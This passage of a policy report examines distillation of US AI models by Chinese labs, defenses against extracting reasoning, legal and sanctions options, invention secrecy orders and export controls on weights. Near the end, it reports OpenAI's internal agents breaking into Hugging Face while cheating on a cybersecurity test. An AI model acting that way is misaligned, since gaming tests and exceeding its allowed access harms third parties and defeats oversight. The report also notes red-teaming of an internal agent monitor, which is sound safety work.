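Copying a model this way may not require many outputs, though. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a large Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a developer pays for a difficult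 answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

Distillation works best for skills the student model nearly has. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that another model's outputs are more immediately useful in post-training than in pretraining. Post-training refines how a model does particular tasks. A few thousand worked examples might teach a well-pretrained student to plan a coding task or use a search tool, but they won't give it broad knowledge it never learned.

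The teacher's reasoning is more useful for training a student than its answers are. Suppose a teacher writes 2,000 tokens of working before giving a one-line answer to a math problem. A student that sees the working gets an example of every step, which a student that sees only the answer has to work out for itself. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* makes the same point about the company's models, whose hidden reasoning can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

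A strong model can also improve a weaker one by grading its answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. In reinforcement learning, the weaker model tries many answers and learns from the scores they get. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude as a grader in this way.

Distillation transfers two things badly, and the first is the training method. The student's developer sees the teacher's outputs but not how the teacher was trained, so it may need a newer teacher for its next improvement. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

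A student model may also lack its teacher's safeguards. Some of these are separate programs that screen requests, so training on the teacher's answers can't copy them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distilled models could help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. General reasoning ability carries over from one field to another, so a developer can't solve the problem just by having its model refuse dangerous questions.

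### Why selling access gives some capability away

The good answers that customers pay for are also good training data. If an exchange contains 5,000 tokens and the model's developer charges $25 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges cost roughly $2 million. The student's developer still has to pay for pretraining and the distillation run, but it gets examples that would have cost far more to commission from human experts.

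A single request from a distiller can look exactly like one from an ordinary customer, so developers search for patterns across many requests. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that technical measures can't enforce a ban on distillation, because anyone who legitimately receives a model's outputs can use them as training data.

Developers can hide or summarize a model's reasoning, which withholds the most valuable part of the output but also makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached an answer. More drastically, they can decline to sell the model at all. By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But if distillation pushes developers to keep their best models internal for longer, rivals will know less about how capable those models are. In Fudenberg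 and Koh's model of racing companies, a longer delay before deployment makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

### The allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said this broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China. In September it made further accusations, with much higher numbers. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to each company.

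| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

These totals are a poor guide to how much each company gained. In February, MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be 14 times the number of training examples in the Shanghai project. Companies also used some exchanges to clean or grade data rather than to collect answers.

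Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but it relied mostly on account data that outsiders can't check. It also gains commercially if governments act against its rivals. Its claims have some outside support. OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and VOA reports that OpenAI linked part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot.

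A new model may have little protection from copying once it is released. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By contrast, a patent office would take 18 months to publish an application.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot over ten days. If this is true, anyone who judged Moonshot's Kimi model by using it as a customer may have overestimated it, and so overestimated how close Moonshot was to the frontier.

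### What changed in October

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data because of new measures. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and punishes persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and bills for blocked queries.

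Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At 0.1%, it would wrongly block 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic also says it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In an automated test, attackers trying to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

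Both results come from the companies themselves, and neither measures how much less the student models learned. Anthropic described its evidence as early, and it can't count distillation it doesn't detect. Even a large cut in volume could leave enough data to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by 99%, 1.5 million would have remained, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Losing reasoning data probably matters more than losing volume.

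### How the accused companies and Beijing replied

Moonshot denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model and told Chinese media that the improvements came from changes to its architecture. Zhipu didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the October accusations. Alibaba didn't respond to questions about its research papers.

At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official who knew about the exchange, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitment.

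The Reuters investigation gives some independent evidence of how common the practice is. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In one 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

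These documents don't prove the American companies' more serious claims. Researchers who name GPT-4o in a published paper aren't acting covertly, and a small academic dataset is very different from a campaign of 151 million exchanges. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories, but they don't tell companies to distill American models. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organized collection begins.

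### How much did distillation add?

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, has given the most specific estimate. In July he put the American lead at six to nine months on average and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If so, distillation halved the lead. If methods improve threefold a year, six to nine months of progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 1.7 to 2.3.

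Chhabra didn't explain how he arrived at the longer figure, and his company was urging Congress to tighten export controls at the time. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed the gap. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

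Fedasiuk supports sanctions against fraudulent extraction but thinks Washington exaggerates its importance. He accepts that distillation helps Chinese laboratories get models to start reasoning. But he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and credits Moonshot with developing its own system for coordinating many agents. He concludes that ending the extraction would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

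Independent measurements don't resolve the disagreement. MIRI's estimate of algorithmic progress reflects distillation and Ho and colleagues' doesn't, but the two estimates differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of distillation by comparing them.

A better test would be to train identical copies of a pretrained model, giving some the rival's outputs and others only data the developer could have made itself. OpenAI used a related design to study how cyber skills transfer, starting every run from the same student model and comparing training on the teacher's visible outputs with training that added its exact reasoning. Such an experiment can show how much the outputs help one student model. Researchers would need to know what Moonshot and Zhipu trained on to measure how much distillation added to Kimi or GLM.

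### Separating the crackdown from the chip limits

The stronger defenses of autumn 2026 offered another kind of test of whether rivals depended on distillation, since those that did should have slowed down. But within weeks, on 19 November, another restriction took effect, a US Commerce Department rule that limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* gives the threshold as computing power equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

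A week later, Reuters reported delays at two Chinese laboratories. Its account in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes them to different causes:

- Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The same person said that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
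- Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is a forecast about chips, not an effect of the crackdown on distillation.

The dates support this division. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why a huge model wasn't ready that month, though suppliers may have started to pull back earlier. The crackdown on distillation probably explains some of Zhipu's initial delay, and the chip rule probably explains most of any later delay. The evidence for the crackdown's role is still one anonymous source who said "partly", and large training runs are often late for ordinary technical reasons.

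Chan expects the same division across the industry. He told VOA that defenses against distillation would affect some laboratories sooner because they disrupt the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing would have a major impact on the pretraining of flagship models. The chip rule will also affect companies differently, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers, whereas Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to run models on Chinese chips.

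The two policies also affect each other. Distillation partly makes up for a shortage of chips, because a developer that trains on another model's answers avoids some of the computation needed to find them. But Anthropic points out that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips. A company with fewer chips can make less use of the outputs it collects.

Even a short delay could affect the speed of the race. If GLM-5.5 slipped from November to March, the four-month delay would be as long as the gap Epoch AI estimated between open-weight and closed models in May. But Chinese developers are already adapting. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in late November and claims that a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match others three or four times its size. According to GSMinfo's summary of the Reuters report, Moonshot began using models from Google and Meta for distillation as OpenAI's and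 Anthropic's became harder to use. Anthropic says Zhipu made a similar switch, giving up on Anthropic's best-protected public model and turning to an older one and to a model from another American company. One developer's defenses may therefore achieve little if others don't match them.

### Legal routes and their weak points

**Terms of service** are the most obvious basis for a lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, so the terms may not bind a company that gets the outputs from someone else. The developer also has to prove who was behind an account, and a US judgment may be hard to enforce in China. Some US courts also have doubts about such terms. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed contract claims over copied social media posts, partly because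 they conflicted with copyright law.

**Copyright** gives developers even weaker protection. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so much of what a model writes has no copyright. If a customer contributes enough to an output for it to be copyrighted, the developers' usual terms leave the copyright with the customer. Copyright also protects only the wording of an answer, not the model's ability to produce it.

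A copyright claim is awkward for the developers, because they argue that they may train on other people's copyrighted writing without permission. A rival could use the same argument against them. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how people mocked Anthropic's February post. Five months earlier, the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it downloaded their books from pirate libraries. When the article appeared, Anthropic hadn't announced any lawsuit against the three laboratories.

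**Trade secret law** might protect hidden reasoning, since developers work to conceal it. Answers that anyone can buy are much less secret, and studying a product to learn how it works is normally lawful. But the law treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, so a copier's use of fraudulent accounts would help the developer's case. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using automated queries to copy a large share of an insurance database could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. A developer could similarly argue that millions of answers reveal something that no single answer does. It would still have to define the secret, which is hard when the secret is a general ability to write code.

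**Computer access law** punishes people who get into systems without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to see information doesn't break the main federal statute by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A developer therefore has a weak case against a customer who merely breaches the terms of service, and a stronger one against a company that keeps coming back after being told to stop. Even then, the violation is the access, and it's unclear whether a court would order the company to withdraw a model it had already trained.

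**Sanctions** avoid many of these problems because the government doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. The usual proposal is to add companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations that US exporters can't supply with certain goods without a license. But this may add little to existing restrictions. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and the conduct Anthropic alleges took place in the summer of 2026. Financial sanctions would hurt more, especially for companies with foreign customers, but they wouldn't remove an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

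### US policy in December 2026

The US government has condemned large-scale covert distillation but hasn't made distillation itself illegal. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on theft, and said the government was finding watermarks from American models in Chinese ones. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios then accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic said in September that most of the requests relayed in Moonshot's campaign went to Opus, another Claude model.

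On 23 July, Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale attacks amounting to theft. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation in mid-November, the department pointed to such statements, which suggests that the government hadn't yet carried out the threat.

Congress has been cautious too. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in October. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to define "AI distillation attacks" and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The bill, which went to the House science committee, wouldn't prohibit anything, but an agreed definition might help companies share evidence and courts tell an attack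 from ordinary use. The House has reportedly passed another bill, H.R. 8283, which would also need to pass the Senate.

No agreement on distillation seems to have come out of the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, held around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one AI agreement, to keep humans involved in military decisions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that major disputes over AI chips and export controls were left unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip curbs among the things analysts expected to test the relationship.

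### Whether the law should restrict it

The main safety argument for restricting distillation is that copying a model spreads its dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic cites Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which it says drew on cyber skills extracted from American models. According to The Tribune, a US government testing center rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The concern is serious, but a rule about distillation would delay the spread of such capabilities rather than prevent it, because users can often strip the safeguards from an open-weight model however its developer trained it.

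Restriction could also widen the leader's lead. In the 2013 race model with public information and an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and the closest rivals of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are probably each other. Keeping Moonshot further behind wouldn't give any of them more time relative to the other two. It would help mainly if they, or the US government, feared a Chinese victory much more than a domestic one.

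Distillation is an ordinary part of AI research. Frontier laboratories distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and small developers use the outputs of larger models to build specialized ones. Fedasiuk argues that making all models impossible to distill would protect two or three frontier laboratories and disadvantage everyone else. A broad ban on distillation could also discourage academics from studying how capabilities and safeguards transfer between models.

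The leading developers have a reason to fight distillation even without a ban, because it threatens their income. They already pay for defenses, and the results they report for autumn 2026 suggest that these can work faster than a lawsuit. But blocking a suspicious customer means losing its payments, possibly to a developer with weaker defenses. This is an argument for common technical standards, which the AI Cyber Defense Act would encourage.

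Fedasiuk proposes sanctions for industrial-scale fraud while leaving distillation itself lawful. This seems the better rule, since it would cover the conduct Anthropic alleges without threatening a researcher who trains a small model on a few thousand answers. But the government would have to show that a particular company had committed fraud, and so far that company's competitors hold most of the evidence.

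## Secrecy ordered by governments

A government can order a company to keep an invention secret or forbid it to export the invention, whereas patents, lawsuits and terms of service leave a company free to reveal its own secrets. But the US government has little power over the methods of an AI laboratory that neither applies for patents nor works on government contracts. It wrote one rule specifically to restrict exports of model weights, but never enforced it and removed it in November 2026.

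### What the US government can order

A secrecy order applies to an invention in a patent application. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, now in the U.S. Code as *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but may lose its rights in the invention if it violates the order by disclosing it.

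The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The US government imposed 356 new ones that year, compared with 125 the year before and 45 in 2020. Nobody outside government knows how many concern AI because, according to the Federation, the current criteria are also secret. Applicants seldom challenge the orders. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that the patent office receives about five petitions a year to lift one.

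An AI laboratory can avoid all this by keeping a training method as a trade secret, because the defense agencies then have no patent application to review.

Classification covers a wider range of subjects but applies to fewer people. Officials can classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it is owned by, controlled by or produced for the government. They normally can't classify a method that a laboratory develops with its own money for its own products. The main exception is nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design even if a private citizen worked it out alone, but Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

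Export controls apply when an item, its buyer or its destination is on a government list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the main list. According to SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, BIS's definition of "export" includes disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, even in a phone call or on a factory tour. Disclosures to US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. If BIS listed AI training methods, a laboratory might need a license before some of its own researchers could read its code.

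Governments can also set security requirements for AI laboratories. Companies with classified contracts must follow federal security rules. The requirements for other developers are looser. California makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Neither law forbids companies from publishing their methods or weights.

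### Secret patents in the Second World War

The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), which studied the wartime forerunner of today's law. Between 1940 and 1945, the US patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications, including work on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

Patent examiners forwarded any application that seemed related to national defense. Specialists from four agencies then reviewed it, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough to make it secret. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the information could be useful to the enemy. All four agencies had to agree to lift an order early, which could take two to six months and rarely happened before 1945. An inventor who broke an order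 risked two years in prison.

Reviewers tended to pick important inventions, and the secret patents went on to receive more citations than ordinary ones, so a simple comparison would make secrecy look harmless. To get around this, Gross used the fact that the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, on 30 November 1945. By then, an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. He compared each year's secret patents with ordinary patents from the same year and technical class, then looked at how the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

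Longer secrecy reduced later work that built on an invention. Among patents whose owners had no contract with the government's wartime research office, secret ones filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. The difference came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years afterward, then faded. Other inventors therefore seem to have lost a few years of follow-on work, but not the ideas themselves. Gross found no such effect for the research office's contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

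Companies with many secret patents were also less likely to keep patenting in the affected fields until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small companies and those without a government customer. These companies may have invented less or only patented less. Gross leans toward the first explanation because large companies would have been more likely than small ones to switch from patents to trade secrets.

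To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, he searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. Terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and 1946, while about 10% of terms from ordinary patents appeared. By 1949 there was no significant difference. The catalogs cover one company in one industry, and other companies may have sold products that did the same job.

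The orders kept inventions out of print. Gross tracked how often 1,143 new terms from patent titles appeared in the text of other patents and in Google Books. Terms from secret patents did not become more common until 1945, when most of the orders ended.

But a secret that is never published can still reach a foreign government. Gross left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which the government guarded even more closely. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

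### The attempt to restrain cryptography

In the late 1970s the US government tried to restrain research in cryptography, where university researchers were making major discoveries on their own. Groups at Stanford and MIT had developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, warned a professional society that presenting such work at conferences might violate arms export rules. The researchers presented it anyway. The following year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that using those rules to block publication of private research would be unconstitutional.

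In 1978 the US patent office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners. Davida and Nicolai protested publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months. By 1981 the NSA had settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was more successful at keeping its own research secret. Its mathematician Clifford Cocks worked out the essentials of the best-known public-key method in 1973, and the agency didn't reveal this until 1997. But the MIT group found the same method independently in 1977, so GCHQ had exclusive knowledge of it for only about four years. Exclusive knowledge of a similar advance in AI would probably last for less time, because many more people are working on the same problems.

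### The export control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights (ECCN 4E091). The control covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS didn't believe that any existing model met the criteria.

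Exporting such weights to any country would have required a license unless an exception applied. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, for which BIS expected to approve applications. BIS expected to refuse most other applications. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export their own models to most destinations. The rule also covered weights that a developer had trained abroad using advanced chips under US jurisdiction.

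The control had two large gaps. First, it exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computing power than the largest published one. If Alibaba had released a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the control would have lapsed for every closed American model below that level, however good its training methods. Second, the classification didn't necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code, so it would have protected the trained weights much better than the knowledge needed to repeat the training.

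Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the under secretary in charge of BIS told officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed ECCN 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

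Advanced chips and their associated software and technology remain controlled. "Technology" here means know-how about the chips, not methods for training models on them. The same rule created the license requirement that now limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, and that BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

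The new rule can still affect some transfers of models indirectly. Holland & Knight report that, according to the rule's preamble, the license requirement extends to a data center whose customer is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. General export rules probably still require a license to send unpublished American weights to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company such as Zhipu. But an American laboratory shipping its weights to most other places would no longer face a control written specifically for model weights.

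### China's list of restricted technologies

China comes closer to having an export control on algorithms. Its government keeps a catalog of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. When a license is required, a company has to get approval before it negotiates seriously with a foreign buyer, then the license itself once it has signed a contract. In August 2020 the government added technology for recommending content based on analysis of users' data. The United States was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

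The TikTok case shows that a state can control whether a company sells an algorithm as part of a business. It is much weaker evidence that a state can keep a method secret. The Chinese government hasn't tried very hard to keep language model methods secret. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights for anyone to download, often with papers about their methods. Restricting travel would protect unpublished ideas more directly. In 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports.

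### Guarding a file and guarding an idea

Model weights are easier to protect than ideas because they are large. The weights of a model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Zhipu's GLM-5.4, take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. If a laboratory limited all traffic out of the system that stores them to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 17 days to copy them. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to about four days, which would still give the laboratory time to notice the theft. The laboratory can also log every attempt to read the file and require two people to approve a copy.

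*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states even when stealing the weights is a top priority for them. The report recommends keeping few copies, limiting who can access them and hardening the software through which staff and customers use the model. It concludes that reaching the highest level would take years and probably require government help.

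Measures to secure model weights would do little to protect an algorithmic secret that fits in a sentence. In 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of the company's technology from a discussion forum. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so even perfect security for the weights would not have prevented the theft.

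To protect its ideas, a laboratory has to control the people who know them, which quickly becomes harder as their number grows. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance per year of revealing a secret, whether by carelessness, by changing jobs or by working for a spy. The secret then has about a 90% chance of surviving the year if ten people know it, but only about 5% if 300 do. A laboratory could keep each idea within a small team, but researchers would then repeat each other's failed experiments and miss ways to combine their results.

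The seriousness of the espionage is hard to judge because companies have reasons not to publicize thefts. In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, wrote to AI companies to ask about attempts to steal their technology. Congress probably doesn't have a reliable count if a member has to ask the companies by letter. Requiring companies to report serious attempts confidentially to the government would give policymakers better evidence without telling rivals what the thief was after.

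### Whether state secrecy makes a race safer

People who favor state secrecy hope it would lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work. Gross's evidence that wartime secrecy orders kept inventions from spreading supports the idea that secrecy could lengthen the lead. But a longer lead wouldn't necessarily lead to more safety work, because a secrecy order doesn't require anyone to use the time for safety, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing each other.

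A government could change that by letting laboratories share secrets under its supervision, as wartime contractors did, and requiring participants to meet safety conditions. This would be closer to a national AI project than to a secrecy order. It would also favor companies that already work with the government, and Gross's results suggest that small companies outside the arrangement would suffer most of the harm.

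A rival can also learn from secrecy that it is in a race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the work had become secret because it was leading to a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. A halt in publication would be a weaker signal for AI today, because the leading laboratories have already stopped publishing much of their work for commercial reasons. But if the US government suddenly classified their research, China might reasonably conclude that they had found something of military importance.

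Domestic research would probably slow as well, both because follow-on work would be lost and because American AI depends heavily on people born elsewhere. MacroPolo, a US think tank, estimated that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Many may since have become citizens or permanent residents, but a rule that kept the others away from training methods would deprive American laboratories of staff and might send some of them to Chinese competitors. Such a rule would be a poor way to protect an American lead, though someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might accept these effects.

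Espionage further weakens the case for secrecy orders, because spies don't obey them. Historians often estimate that stolen information saved the Soviet bomb program a year or two. The leading AI laboratories may be only months apart, so a much smaller time saving could erase the lead. Classification also tends to hide capabilities along with methods, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, hiding capabilities makes it harder for competitors to stop racing.

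These objections apply much less to protecting weights. A government can help a laboratory guard its weights without stopping its researchers from publishing, changing jobs or working with foreign colleagues, and rivals can still make the same discoveries. Better security would also make it less risky to pause. A laboratory that stops training for six months keeps its lead over a slower rival only if that rival can't steal the model in the meantime.

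## What secrecy costs, and disclosure that bypasses rivals

In the 2013 race model, hiding capabilities is better when enmity is high or when capability matters much more than cutting corners. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. In the same paper, they recommend lowering enmity by sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. All of these are difficult for teams that won't tell each other how far they have got.

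The model's formulas can be used to calculate how much openness would have to reduce enmity to offset its dangers. Take two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2. The risk of disaster is 19% if capabilities are private and 23% if they are public. If openness lowered enmity to 0.4, the public risk would also be 19%, so a modest gain in trust would cancel the harm. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, enmity would have to fall to about 0.19 for the public risk to match the private risk of 5%. Secrecy is therefore much easier to justify in the second race, unless it causes other harms.

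### Costs that the race model leaves out

**Safety findings don't spread.** In the model, a team can be as safe as it likes by giving up some speed. Real laboratories also have to discover how to make their systems safe, and a flaw one finds may exist in the others' systems too. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Other laboratories can check for the same flaws only if someone tells them what to look for.

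AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that a secret military program would prevent the open research and broad collaboration needed to control very capable AI. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much secrecy reduces safety research. The closest evidence is Gross's finding that wartime secrecy orders reduced later work on the inventions they covered, most of which were not safety inventions.

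**Companies can't check whether rivals keep agreements.** A company that promises to slow down but hides its unreleased systems could build a secret lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes how this kind of lead undermines restraint.

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), countries negotiating nuclear inspections pressed to protect commercial as well as state secrets. Those that led an industry seemed especially worried about their intellectual property, and countries objected more to inspections of the parts of the supply chain where they were ahead. They still reached agreements, partly by limiting what inspectors could do. Leading AI developers would probably have the same worry, since a data center contains valuable methods as well as evidence of compliance.

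AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that imprecise measurements could lead two countries to different conclusions about the balance of power, so that both enter a war expecting to win. Secrecy adds to this danger, though openness wouldn't remove it, because the measurements would still be poor.

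**Outsiders can't judge risks from systems they haven't seen.** GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released it. If methods improve threefold a year, seven months of progress is equivalent to about 1.9 times the computing power. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it didn't plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. These are only two cases, and a longer gap isn't always a bad sign, because part of the delay is time spent on safety testing.

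Internal AI systems can cause harm before they are sold. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A regulator that examined only released products would have learned about this danger too late.

### Transparency laws and trade secrets

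A law that requires publication informs rivals along with everyone else. Three recent laws deal with this problem in different ways.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report on new models when they release them. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

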